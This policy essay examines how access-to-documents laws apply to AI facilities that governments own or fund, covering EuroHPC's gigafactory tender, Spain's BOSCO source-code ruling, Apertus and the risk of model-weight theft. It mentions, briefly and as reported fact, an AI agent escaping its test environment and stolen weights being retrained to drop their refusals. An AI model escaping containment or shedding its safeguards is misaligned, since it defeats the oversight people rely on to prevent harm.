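# Transparency law and model weight security at publicly co-owned AI facilities

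## Publicly co-owned AI facilities, model weights and access-to-documents law

Governments in Europe, North America and elsewhere now help pay for computing sites large enough to train advanced AI models, and some of them own part of the equipment. Most of those governments also have access laws, which give the public a right to request documents that public bodies hold. The main access law for European Union institutions is Regulation 1049/2001, and its American counterpart is the Freedom of Information Act of 1966. Legislators wrote these laws with letters, minutes and reports in mind. The laws now also bind public bodies that own, or buy time on, the machines where private companies train models, and it is unclear what the public can obtain from those bodies on request.

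Suppose a resident of Lisbon reads that a company trained its newest model on a supercomputer belonging to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), the EU body that buys and co-owns such machines. She asks EuroHPC for the model's safety evaluation, which records how far the model would help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and how it behaved when testers tried to make it misbehave. She thinks the public paid for the computing and should see the result. The company objects because the document describes testing methods that competitors would like to have, and a few of its pages might help someone do harm. EuroHPC has 15 working days to answer her.

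That request is awkward but fairly ordinary, since EU bodies have dealt with similar ones about medicines and pesticides for years. A request for the model itself would be more unusual. A trained model is a set of files, and EU law defines a document as any content, whatever its medium. If EuroHPC had to hand over those files, the company would permanently lose control of its product. Whether the law could require this depends first on who has the files.

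### Four kinds of record

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. At two bytes per number, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes and one with a trillion takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a consumer drive. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model or retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer's software creates the weights and periodically saves a version to the facility's storage during training. The developer then copies the finished version to its own servers. The facility's operator has no use for the weights, but its administrators control the disks where they are stored, sometimes for months.

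Training details are the data, computing power, settings and methods that went into the model. The developer's engineers write most of these down and keep them. But the facility generates some of its own accord, because it has to account for machine time, and those accounts can tell an outsider more than one might expect. Say they show 10,000 chips of the H100 class (an Nvidia processor that the industry uses as a yardstick) busy on one customer's job for 60 days. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed, the job took

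10,000 chips × 5.18 million seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is twice the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The operator can have this figure even if the customer has told it nothing about the model. Applicants for free public computing time must also describe their projects in writing so that reviewers can rank them.

Evaluations record what a model can do and how it behaves. The developer's staff write most of them, and outside testers or government institutes write the rest. In the EU, developers of models above the AI Act's threshold must test them and document the tests. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, can demand this documentation. A facility that sells machine time is not part of this process and has no ordinary reason to receive its customers' evaluations.

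A developer logs incidents involving the model, such as an agent getting out of its test environment, and must report serious ones to the AI Office if the model is above the threshold. The facility's operator logs incidents at the site, such as intrusions, stolen credentials and failed backups. A public co-owner is much more likely to have the operator's records. Here, "safety records" means evaluations, both kinds of incident records, and the risk reports that developers write from them.

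In the Lisbon case, then, EuroHPC may not have the document. The company has it and the AI Office may have it, but EuroHPC would have it only if a contract or funding condition had required the company to provide it. How likely that is depends on whether EuroHPC is the machine's sole owner, one of several owners, or a customer.

### EuroHPC's supercomputers and AI factories

The 2021 regulation that set up EuroHPC in its present form (available on EUR-Lex) has a different ownership rule for each class of machine. EuroHPC buys the most powerful machines and owns them outright, and the EU pays up to half of the purchase and running costs. EuroHPC co-owns mid-range machines with the authorities of the host country, and the EU's share is capped at 35%. It may own industrial machines alone or co-own them with a consortium of private companies, and the EU again pays up to 35% of the purchase cost.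 A separate hosting entity, usually a national computing centre, runs each machine under a hosting agreement.

That agreement creates some of the documents that a requester might later ask for. By 31 January each year, the hosting entity must give EuroHPC's governing board an audit report and data on how users spent their time on the machine. It must also protect trade secrets while giving users access. Users on the EU's share of the time must follow an open science approach to sharing what they learn, except for small and medium-sized companies doing private innovation work. Commercial use on market terms may take up no more than a fifth of the EU's time. The typical user is therefore a researcher who was going to publish anyway, so conflicts over closed models should be rare, though they could still arise with a company that uses the exception.

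JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany, is the largest of these machines. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (JU) owns all of it and paid for half, according to the inauguration press release, EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025), so the common description of it as jointly owned is wrong. The German federal research ministry and the science ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia split the rest of the cost equally. The state ministry, MKW NRW (2025), put the total at about EUR 500 million. EuroHPC and the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, a German body, allocate the computing time together. The machine has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips and ranked fifth in the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A second European machine of the same class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027.

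JUPITER is also the core of an AI factory, EuroHPC's name for a supercomputer with a support service that helps start-ups and smaller companies build AI on it. In 2024 the Commission proposed adding machines dedicated to AI. Under the wording reproduced by EU Monitor, these would follow the same pattern as the top class of supercomputers, with EuroHPC acquiring and owning them and the EU paying up to half the cost. The Lisbon resident is right to write to EuroHPC about JUPITER, because EuroHPC owns the machine and has an owner's contracts and reports.

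### The gigafactories

AI factories mainly suit medium-sized models. The EU has a newer category for the largest models, the AI gigafactory, which can handle them from development to large-scale use. Its legal basis is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which amended the 2021 rules in January 2026. A consortium, which will normally include private companies, builds and runs the gigafactory. The public side joins as a minority partner under a new Article 12b.

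Under Article 12b, the EU can help fund the computing infrastructure in two ways. It can contribute up to 17% of the capital cost, in which case EuroHPC owns the corresponding part of the equipment for at least five years. If EuroHPC later transfers its part to the consortium, the EU receives the remaining value as computing time. Alternatively, the EU can commit to buying computing time worth up to the same amount, without any ownership of the equipment. In both cases, one or more member states must at least match the EU's money, and the consortium covers everything else, including all the running costs.

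The EU and the states each get computing time in proportion to what they contributed. If the EU paid the full 17% and the states exactly matched it, the public partners would have 34% of the time and the consortium could sell the other 66%. Most of the models trained at such a site would then belong to customers who had no contract with any public body. The EU may give some of the public share free of charge to projects that develop open frontier models, on condition that they make the models widely available, so no question about weights will arise for that part.

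The Council of the European Union also required each gigafactory to have a public governance body, with members from the Commission and the paying states. Certain access deals with entities from outside the EU, changes in control of the facility and significant changes in its strategic purpose all need this body's approval. The hosting entity must give EuroHPC the same yearly audit report and usage data as hosts of the older supercomputers do. Public bodies will therefore hold documents from these duties, but the duties do not cover evaluations of customers' models.

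In July 2026, EuroHPC chose to buy computing time, one of the two ways of paying. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) commits the public side to periodic payments at an agreed price over a term such as five years. The tender documents call this the "Off-take model". EuroHPC runs the tender for itself and as agent for the national authorities that have signed up, and describes the public side as a "strategic anchor customer". The tender has two lots, each with a firm first phase and a second phase that depends on the next long-term EU budget.

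| | Lot 1, medium scale | Lot 2, large scale |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 4 | 3 |
| Phase 1: minimum chips per site (H100-equivalent) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Phase 1: EU payment per site | EUR 100 million | EUR 200 million |
| Phase 2: minimum chips per site (H100-equivalent) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Phase 2: further EU payment per site, at most | EUR 400 million | EUR 800 million |

In its first phase, a Lot 1 site needs to be only slightly larger than JUPITER, which EuroHPC rates at about 24,000 H100-equivalents. The public stake is also small for a facility described as "co-owned". EuroHPC estimates that one gigafactory will cost at least EUR 4–5 billion. The first-phase EU payment to a medium site is 2–2.5% of that, or about twice as much with the states' matching money. The 17% cap also applies in each phase, so a consortium would have to spend about EUR 5.9 billion on computing equipment to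 receive the full EUR 1 billion that the tender offers for a large site.

*The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the think tank Open Future, puts the EU's contribution at EUR 1 billion committed for the first phase and EUR 4 billion envisaged for the second. It criticises who may use the rest of the capacity, because the tender lets large foreign cloud companies act as anchor customers and run their own part of the site with operational autonomy. Open Future expects that the customers large enough to make these investments profitable will include the companies on which Europe wants to depend less. This also matters for access to documents, because an AI developer that buys capacity through a cloud company is one more contract removed from EuroHPC. The tender does extend user screening to these resellers' customers, and its security conditions include the aim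 that customers keep exclusive control of their own models.

No gigafactory exists yet. The call for seven sites opened on 30 July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). In October the Commission extended the deadline to 3 December because no offers had come in, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). As of 5 December, no bidders had been publicly named and no award had been made.

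Two of the expected bids suggest what public involvement might look like. Portugal planned one at Sines, with the state development bank in charge and up to EUR 200 million of national public money for computing time, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). That is the matching sum for a large site. Spain's candidate is at Móra la Nova in Catalonia, where the regional government approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land in November, as Segre reported in *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026).

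*La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (Economía Digital, 2026) lists the members of the Spanish consortium as Telefónica, the builder ACS, the bank Santander, the AI company Multiverse Computing, the Catalan government and SETT, the Spanish state's technology investment body. Two public bodies would therefore belong to the consortium that runs the Móra la Nova facility, while EuroHPC would be a customer there.

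Under this tender, the EU will co-fund gigafactories but not co-own them, so it will not automatically have an owner's files on what happens at every site. Public co-ownership is still possible if a state or region joins the consortium, as in Spain. An existing AI factory can also scale up into a gigafactory under Article 12b, in which case the earlier public support counts towards the EU's share and EuroHPC may already own machines on the site. EuroHPC could also take the ownership route in a later call.

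The right of access applies to documents, not machines, so ownership matters mainly because it affects which documents a public body receives. A body that has an evaluation on file must deal with a request for it even if it owns no equipment, while a body that owns a whole supercomputer has no evaluation to release if it never received one. Owners sign hosting agreements, inspect sites and receive security reports. Customers mostly get invoices and usage figures, plus whatever else their contracts entitle them to.

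### Comparable facilities elsewhere

Other governments have made different arrangements, and "co-owned" fits few of them exactly.

| Facility | Owner or operator | Who pays | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI (UK) | University of Bristol | UK government | Full system opened in July 2025 |
| Alps (Switzerland) | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, part of the university ETH Zurich | Swiss federal government, through ETH | Opened in September 2024 |
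| US Department of Energy partnerships with Nvidia, AMD and others | The department's national laboratories host the machines; the companies supply them | Department and companies together | Announced in October 2025 |
| Empire AI (New York) | Non-profit consortium of universities and research institutes | State of New York, members, private donors | First system running since 2024 |
| CalCompute (California) | None yet; a state-appointed consortium is to design it | State of California, if the legislature votes the money | Law signed in September 2025; consortium's report due by 1 January 2027 |

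Isambard-AI and Alps are straightforwardly public machines, each run by a university. The American federal partnerships most resemble the European gigafactories, because they combine private capital with public sites and both sides use the computing power. A dispute over a company's closed model seems most likely in these partnerships. CalCompute is still at the planning stage.

The conflict never arose for Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions trained on Alps. In September 2025 they published its weights and training methods online, along with an account of the data, so nobody needs an access law to obtain them. The difficult cases all involve a developer that wants to keep its model closed.

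### How a request for a document runs

Articles 2 to 4 of Regulation 1049/2001 are a good model because most other access laws have the same parts in a slightly different order. The regulation's text covers the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, but the EU treaties extend the right of access to the Union's other bodies, including EuroHPC.

Any EU citizen, resident of a member state or company with its registered office in one may request documents, without giving a reason. This is usually a strength of access laws, but here it creates a security risk. A journalist, a competitor and a shell company acting for a foreign intelligence service all have the same right if they meet these conditions, and the institution cannot require them to keep the documents secret. The EU courts treat release to one person as release to everyone.

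The right of access covers documents that an institution holds, which under Article 2 means documents it has drawn up or received and has in its possession. Article 3 defines a document broadly as any content, on paper or in electronic form, that concerns the institution's policies, activities or decisions. An evaluation that a company sent to EuroHPC with an application for computing time would clearly qualify. A customer's weights on a disk that EuroHPC owns are much more doubtful, since EuroHPC neither wrote nor received them in any normal sense. The right covers only existing documents, so an institution does not have to carry out or write up a new evaluation because somebody asks for one.

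If EuroHPC does hold the document, it considers the exemptions (EU law calls them exceptions), which Article 4 sorts into two groups. Under the absolute exemptions, the institution must refuse access if release would undermine public security, defence, international relations, the financial or economic policy of the Union or a member state, or the privacy of an individual, regardless of any public interest in disclosure. The balanced exemptions protect commercial interests, including intellectual property, along with court proceedings, legal advice, and the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits. If release would undermine one of these interests, the institution must refuse unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A similar rule, with a higher bar for harm, protects an institution's internal deliberations.

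The difference can decide whether the resident gets a document. Suppose the evaluation has a chapter on how the testers got the model to explain a step in making a pathogen. If EuroHPC can show that publishing the chapter would undermine public security, the resident cannot get it, however strong her argument about public money. If EuroHPC can show only that the chapter would embarrass the company or help its rivals, she can answer that people have a right to know how dangerous the model is, and EuroHPC has to weigh that interest against the harm to the company. In both cases, the EU courts require the risk of harm to be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical.

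National laws differ from the EU's on which exemptions require a public interest test. The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 requires one for its general national security and commercial exemptions, but its exemption for information that a public authority received in confidence is absolute. The US Freedom of Information Act has nine exemptions, and those for classified national security information and for trade secrets and confidential commercial information contain no public interest test. Since 2016, however, US agencies can withhold a document only if they foresee harm from its release or another law forbids disclosure. A request for the same evaluation could therefore have a different outcome in Brussels than in Bristol or Washington.

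EuroHPC has to consult the company that wrote the evaluation before deciding whether to release it, unless it is already clear that the document must or must not be released. The company has no veto, and EuroHPC has to defend the decision it makes. Member states have a somewhat stronger position, because a state may ask an EU institution to get its agreement before releasing a document that originated from that state. In *Sweden v Commission* (2007), the EU's Court of Justice held that a state refusing agreement has to give reasons based on the exemptions in the regulation. This could matter quite often at a gigafactory, because the host state pays at least as much as the EU and will write many of the documents.

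When an exemption covers only part of a document, Article 4(6) requires the institution to remove the exempt passages and release the rest. Partial release is probably the realistic outcome for the Lisbon resident, if EuroHPC has the evaluation at all. She might receive the list of risks that the testers examined, the overall findings and the date, with the pathogen chapter and the account of the company's testing tools blacked out. Evaluations, incident records and training details suit partial release because they contain passages that can be removed. No part of a weights file is both harmless and informative on its own, so the decision on weights is in practice all or nothing.

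Exemptions also last only as long as the content needs protecting, and for 30 years at most, though an institution can extend them beyond that for commercial interests, privacy and documents with a formal security classification. These limits may matter sooner for AI than the drafters imagined, since a model that was the best in the world in one year can be obsolete two years later, which weakens the case for keeping its evaluation secret.

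If EuroHPC refuses all or part of the request, the resident has 15 working days to ask it to reconsider by filing a confirmatory application. EuroHPC then has 15 working days to reply. In exceptional cases, it can extend its deadline once at either stage by another 15 working days. If it doesn't reply in time, that counts as a refusal. After the confirmatory stage, she can complain to the European Ombudsman, who can criticise the decision but cannot overturn it, or bring an action before the EU's General Court within two months. If the court annuls the refusal, EuroHPC has to decide again in line with the judgment.

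If EuroHPC decides to release the document, the company can challenge the decision in the same court. It will normally ask for an interim order at the same time, since a judgment in its favour would be of little use once the document was public.

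## The case for disclosure: public funding and public scrutiny

The argument for giving the Lisbon resident her document starts with money. When a government spends taxes on computing time, taxpayers can't tell whether it spent them well unless they see the results. Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates public bodies, makes this claim in a membership appeal, *Se te debe una explicación* ("You are owed an explanation"). It promises readers a precise and checkable account of decisions officials take in their name and with their taxes. A minister's assurance that a model is safe would not satisfy Civio, because nobody outside the ministry could check it.

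Secrecy hides failures as well as know-how. Developers will call their evaluations commercially sensitive whether they have a clever testing method to protect or an alarming result to hide, and outsiders cannot tell which. In its management report for 2025, Civio describes an AI system for detecting skin cancer, trained almost exclusively on data from white people, that missed one melanoma in three and mistook one harmless mole in five for cancer. Evaluation results like these error rates would be of little use to a competitor, but patients and hospitals would badly want to know them.

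People who favour disclosure don't want to depend on regulators alone for oversight. A regulator may be short of staff, come to see things as the companies do, or take years to act. A public co-owner is even less suitable as the only check, because it has a stake in the facility's success and an incident would embarrass it as much as the customer.

### Who makes the argument, and about what

The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) promotes software that anyone may use, study, share and change. Its campaign "Public Money? Public Code!" asks governments to release the software they pay for under a free licence. FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* adds a reason unrelated to funding: software in a public administration can affect the lives of people who never use it themselves. The article does not discuss AI models.

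As part of a coalition on AI, Civio wants a mandatory national register of algorithms, and wants outsiders to be able to audit any automated system that affects decisions about rights, public money or oversight. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, and ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation based in London, pressed for a public register of high-risk AI systems while the EU was drafting the AI Act. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament for the German Pirate Party, sued for the records of iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project on automated lie detection at borders, because he thought the public should see research it had paid for.

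These positions all concern systems that authorities use or research that they fund. They do not directly cover a model that a private company trained on rented time in a partly public facility. Extending them to that model requires arguing that public money in the machine gives the public a claim on whatever customers make with it, which goes fairly far beyond what these campaigns argue.

The public-funding argument for disclosure works better for some customers than for others. If a start-up gets free time on JUPITER, taxpayers have paid for its training run, and FSFE's principle fits with little adjustment. A company that buys time from a gigafactory's consortium at the market price has paid for its own training run. The public partners' money buys their own share of the time. The company benefits from that money only indirectly, because EuroHPC's promise to be an anchor customer helped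 get the site built. Governments give many businesses the same kind of indirect benefit when they build roads and power lines, and nobody thinks this gives the public a right to see those businesses' files.

### BOSCO: the request and the refusals

The best legal support for disclosure comes from a Spanish dispute about electricity bills. Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) ended the dispute with *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), which also contains the fullest account of what happened.

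Spain gives poorer households a discount on electricity. Under the rules described in the judgment, the discount is 35% for vulnerable consumers and 50% for severely vulnerable ones. Households apply to their electricity supplier, which enters their details into BOSCO, a program the government put into service in November 2017. BOSCO checks the details against official databases and reports that the applicant meets the conditions, does not meet them, or cannot be checked. The supplier must follow the result, and neither the supplier nor the household learns why an applicant does not meet the conditions.

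Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reported that 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount, far fewer than the 2.5 million the previous government had predicted. It is hard to say how much of the shortfall BOSCO caused. *Spain*, by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, reports more than half a million rejected applications, but also mentions people who had never heard of the discount or gave up on the paperwork. Civio had, however, found two definite errors in BOSCO, which was rejecting widows who qualified and asking large families for a form of consent that the rules did not require.

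On 17 September 2018, Civio asked the ministry responsible for energy for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code (the instructions as programmers write them) and anything else that would explain how it worked. The ministry did not answer, which counts as a refusal in Spain. Civio complained to the Council of Transparency and Good Governance, the authority that reviews refusals. The ministry argued to the Council that source code was not a document, that release would endanger national and public security, and that others could copy the program.

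In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the code. It dismissed the security arguments because the ministry had hardly explained them, but it accepted that intellectual property protected the code. The ministry then released a functional analysis of what the program does and a set of test cases showing how it should respond to different kinds of applicant. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* makes both documents available online.

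This was a decent result by the standards of access law, but Civio went to court because a description of what a program should do doesn't prove what it actually does.

Civio lost twice, before a central administrative court in December 2021 and before the National Court in April 2024. Both courts regarded BOSCO as a mere tool. They reasoned that the law set the conditions for the discount, so anyone refused it could show that they met those conditions without seeing the code. The National Court added that the state could own copyright in a program like any other author.

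On security, both courts relied on a report by the head of information technology at the ministry that ran BOSCO for the energy ministry. He warned that an attacker could study the code for flaws nobody else knew about and exploit them undetected. The attacker might then gain access to other government databases or to applicants' records, including whether they had a disability or were a victim of gender violence. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) highlighted his more striking warnings, including that intruders might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The National Cryptologic Centre, a government cybersecurity body, had also reported that publishing source code makes the flaws in any application more serious.

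### What the Supreme Court decided

By the time the case reached Spain's Supreme Court, the transparency council had changed its position on algorithms in other decisions, and it withdrew instead of defending its refusal, leaving the government to continue alone. On 11 September 2025 the court annulled the earlier decisions and ordered the government to give Civio the code.

The judges rejected the argument that BOSCO was only a tool. The supplier had to follow its answer, so in practice that answer determined who got the discount, and Spain's data protection authority had already classed BOSCO as making automated decisions about individuals. People had trouble contesting a refusal because it came without reasons, and an error in the program, unlike a clerk's mistake, would recur in every similar case. The functional description was not enough to address these problems, because only the code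 would let someone compare the program's instructions with the law line by line.

The court agreed with the government that copyright covered BOSCO, and Civio conceded this at the hearing. But Article 14(2) of the Spanish transparency law allows a limit on access only if it is justified and proportionate in the particular case, and the risk of unauthorized use alone did not meet that test. The judges said that copyright exists mainly to let creators recover their investment, and that this purpose is much weaker when the state writes a program to carry out a public duty and has no market to sell it in. The government could also reduce the risk by attaching conditions, such as a ban on passing the code on, a signed promise to use it only for limited purposes, or a duty of confidentiality.

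The security argument was harder to answer. The Supreme Court could not reopen the lower courts' findings of fact, so it had to accept that disclosure would make flaws in the program more dangerous. It could still decide what followed from that, and it criticised the lower courts for not weighing the risk against anything. The National Cryptologic Centre's point was true of all software. If it were enough to justify a refusal, no one could ever obtain any public program's source code, and a limit that the legislature meant officials to apply case by case would become absolute.

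The court then itself weighed the risks of disclosure against the public's interest in knowing whether a scheme to protect people from energy poverty followed its own rules. It found that the code contained no personal data, that the government had not described the risks precisely enough, and that any risks concerned one narrow operation. Openness could also improve security, because officials who expect outsiders to read their code have a reason to write it carefully, and independent readers find flaws early. The judges pointed to Radar COVID, the contact-tracing app whose code the Spanish government had published during the pandemic. Access to the code was even more important because no independent authority supervised such programs.

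This reasoning supports the disclosure view quite strongly. Two lower courts had accepted official reports about catastrophic risks without asking how likely those risks were or what harm secrecy would do. The transparency council's delay also supports the worry about slow regulators, since it took about five years to adopt the position on algorithms that Civio had urged from the start.

### After the judgment

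Civio won its case, but at the end of 2025 it was still waiting for the ministry to deliver the code and had put enforcement of the judgment on its list for 2026. Such delays are not unusual in Spain. Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that the central government had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, and another 942 at regional and local level. A model may be obsolete in two years, so a right of access that takes seven years to win and longer to enforce is not much use for it.

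Civio has begun to test how far the precedent reaches, using a EUR 25,000 grant from the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports litigation on digital rights (Vink 2026, *Hidden automated decisions for social services*). It is preparing new access requests that cite the judgment, with priority given to algorithms in social security and public employment services. It plans to record the arguments that agencies use to resist the requests and to choose two or three cases to take to court.

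A dispute in Galicia bears more directly on model weights. According to Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026), the regional government has refused to share the model of an AI system that matches unemployed people with job offers, and the regional transparency commission has sided with it. Civio has appealed to Galicia's high court, where the government and the commission argue that publication would deprive them of their "return on investment" and cite unspecified security problems. After BOSCO, a public body will find both arguments hard to defend. A private developer could defend the first more easily, since it invests in models to get a return.

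### How far BOSCO carries

Civio reads the judgment broadly, as covering any algorithm or program that public administrations use and that affects citizens. A more cautious reading would limit it to welfare. Wisner Glusko, in *The Impact of the Bosco Case*, places the ruling in a context of social rights and vulnerability, and the judges referred to the purpose of the electricity discount at each stage of their reasoning. Even the broad reading covers only programs that an administration uses, so it excludes a chatbot that a company trains at Móra la Nova and sells to other companies.

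Most of the court's reasons also apply much less to a tenant's model. The tenant wrote the model itself and hopes to earn money from it, whereas the state wrote BOSCO and owned the copyright. The tenant's model may also make no decisions for the state, while BOSCO decided people's legal rights. The court was worried that nobody supervised BOSCO, but the AI Office supervises the largest general-purpose models, and a judge who thought it did so properly would see less need for public scrutiny.

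Someone who reads BOSCO's code can find the line that turns away widows, but nobody can find such a rule by reading a list of 70 billion model weights. One has to run the model and test it, and an evaluation records the results. For checking how a system behaves, the closest equivalent to BOSCO's source code is therefore arguably the evaluation, together with enough access to the model to repeat it. The Supreme Court's insistence that a functional description is not enough would then count against a developer that published only a glossy summary of its tests.

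The security reasoning is also only partly useful to EuroHPC. Spanish law requires officials to weigh every limit on access, including public security, against the interest in disclosure. EuroHPC could not do the same weighing, because the public security exemption in Regulation 1049/2001 is absolute. It could use only the narrower point that a risk common to all software proves little about a particular file. EuroHPC also could not attach the confidentiality conditions that the Spanish judges suggested, because under EU law it releases a document to everyone or to no one.

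The BOSCO judgment would matter more directly if somebody sent a request to SETT, the Spanish state body in the consortium for Móra la Nova. Spanish law covers documents that a public body has made or acquired in the course of its functions, and Spanish courts would follow BOSCO in weighing the limits. SETT's own papers on why it invested, what it knew about the site's security and who gets the public share of the computing time would be good candidates for disclosure because, like BOSCO, they concern how the state uses its powers and money. The weights of a customer's model are a poor candidate, even if a copy is stored at the site.

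A public authority might also use a model trained at such a facility to decide on benefits. Much of the reasoning in BOSCO would then apply, wherever the model was trained. The authority would still have to deal with the company's copyright, which the Supreme Court did not need to consider because the state had written the program itself.

Elsewhere in Europe, the law on public code is less favourable to disclosure. FSFE, which welcomed BOSCO, points out that the precedent binds only in Spain. A French law of 2016 counts source code among the government documents that authorities must release in certain circumstances, but French courts have still blocked access in some cases. In the Netherlands, an FSFE volunteer asked for the code of an app that streams parliamentary debates and lost in court, even though the app seems to pose very little danger.

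### Apertus and models that are open from the start

Disclosure can come through an access request to a reluctant public body, or the body can choose to publish. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre chose to publish Apertus, an open model trained on the Alps supercomputer. They released the finished weights, the training code and intermediate versions from the training run, under a licence that permits commercial use. Others can use the data documentation to reconstruct much of the training set.

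Apertus shows that a large public machine can be run openly, contrary to one argument for secrecy. Publishing the model did not require the supercomputing centre to expose other users' files or its own defences. Apertus also shows that openness is easiest when developers plan for it. The team used publicly available data and left out material from websites that had opted out of AI training, including pages that crawlers had collected before the owners objected. A company that had trained on licensed books or customers' records could not later publish its data, even if it wanted to.

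What Apertus cannot settle is whether the same policy would be wise for the most capable models. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion weights, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The usual rule of thumb allows six operations per weight for each token:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Apertus was trained with about 60% of the compute at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, and its developers were public institutions with no investors to repay. It is therefore rather weak evidence about what a commercial customer with a much larger model should have to do, though it is good evidence of what a public facility can do.

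The EU can support more projects of this type under Article 12b(11) of Regulation 2026/150, which allows free gigafactory time for open frontier models. This comes close to "public money, public code" for AI, because the public pays for the training and gets the model in return. It is narrower than FSFE's principle because the EU does not have to offer the time, and because a developer could make a model widely available while withholding its training data or safety records. Anyone who wants those records should ask for them in the agreement that grants the time.

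The provision is also evidence against the stronger argument that public funding of a gigafactory obliges every customer to publish its model. If funding alone created that obligation, legislators would have had no reason to offer free computing time in exchange for openness. They seem to have seen openness as something developers could choose whether to provide.

### Whether openness suits every model

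Opponents of disclosure can accept everything about Apertus and still argue that openness suits only some models. Publishing a mid-sized language model for translation and research poses little danger. Publishing a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen is riskier, because nobody can recall the weights once a stranger has a copy, whether by request or by theft. The Supreme Court's remark that many eyes make software safer is of limited help here. Readers can report a flaw in BOSCO and the ministry can correct the one copy that matters, but a developer that learns of a dangerous ability in a published model cannot correct the copies other people have already downloaded.

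This reply seems right for weights, but it does much less to justify secrecy about evaluations. Most of what an evaluation records, such as which risks the testers looked for, how the model did and how sure they were, would not let anyone run the model. But it would let the public check the claim that the model is too dangerous to release. The company that makes this claim usually has a commercial reason to withhold the weights, so its word alone is not very good evidence. A stronger case for keeping a model closed also increases the public's need for some other way to know what is in it.

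Commercial customers might respond to wider disclosure by taking their training runs elsewhere. A gigafactory's consortium has to sell most of its computing time to cover its costs, and a developer worried about disclosure of its evaluations could rent from a private data centre not covered by any access law. The public would then lose the customer without gaining the records. The seriousness of this risk depends on what a facility asks for and when. A demand for weights would drive away nearly every developer of closed models, but a demand for the main evaluation results might matter little to a developer that already publishes similar ones. If customers read the condition before signing, they can factor it into the price or go elsewhere. If they first learn of it when EuroHPC forwards a third party's request, their files are already on the machine.

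## The case for secrecy: protecting model weights from theft

People who put secrecy first worry about mistakes that cannot be undone. If EuroHPC wrongly refuses to give the Lisbon resident the evaluation, it can still send it to her a year later, but if it wrongly releases something that helps a thief reach a model's weights, no court order will bring the copies back. Supporters of secrecy would therefore secure the weights before settling disputes about which documents to release.

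### Expensive to train, cheap to copy

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so anyone with a copy and suitable hardware could generate a million words for under $7. A thief who takes the weights gets the benefit of all the chips, data and research that went into them.

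Copying is also quick. The 2 terabytes of a trillion-weight model come to 16 trillion bits. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, which many households can buy, the transfer takes

(16 × 10¹² bits) ÷ (10⁹ bits per second) = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours.

A thief could therefore transfer the weights from a months-long training run out of the facility overnight. RAND counts the size of the file as an advantage for defenders, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice than that of a one-page memo, but this helps only if someone is monitoring transfers.

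Leading models have leaked before. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week the weights were on the open internet. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of Mistral's models. Both leaks apparently began with someone who had a legitimate copy, which ought to worry a facility with hundreds of outside users.

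The developer of a closed model can limit misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how customers use it and closing the accounts of those who abuse it. These safeguards depend on the model running on servers the developer controls. A thief can retrain a stolen copy to remove the refusals, and the developer cannot see what the thief asks it.

Demand for other companies' models is also high. In a joint advisory, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of copying American models' abilities on an industrial scale. The alleged method was distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, so the advisory is evidence of motive and not of stolen weights. It also suggests a limit to the case for secrecy, because a rival can learn from a model's answers however well the developer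 guards the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies, and sorted defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. It defined each level by the attackers a system at that level should be able to stop. Every level includes the defences of the levels below it.

| Level | Meant to withstand | Main defences added |
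|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard security products, multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, every copy tracked, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, few people with access, joint approval of sensitive actions, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, vetting of investors, four layers |
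| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that of top-secret material, eight layers |

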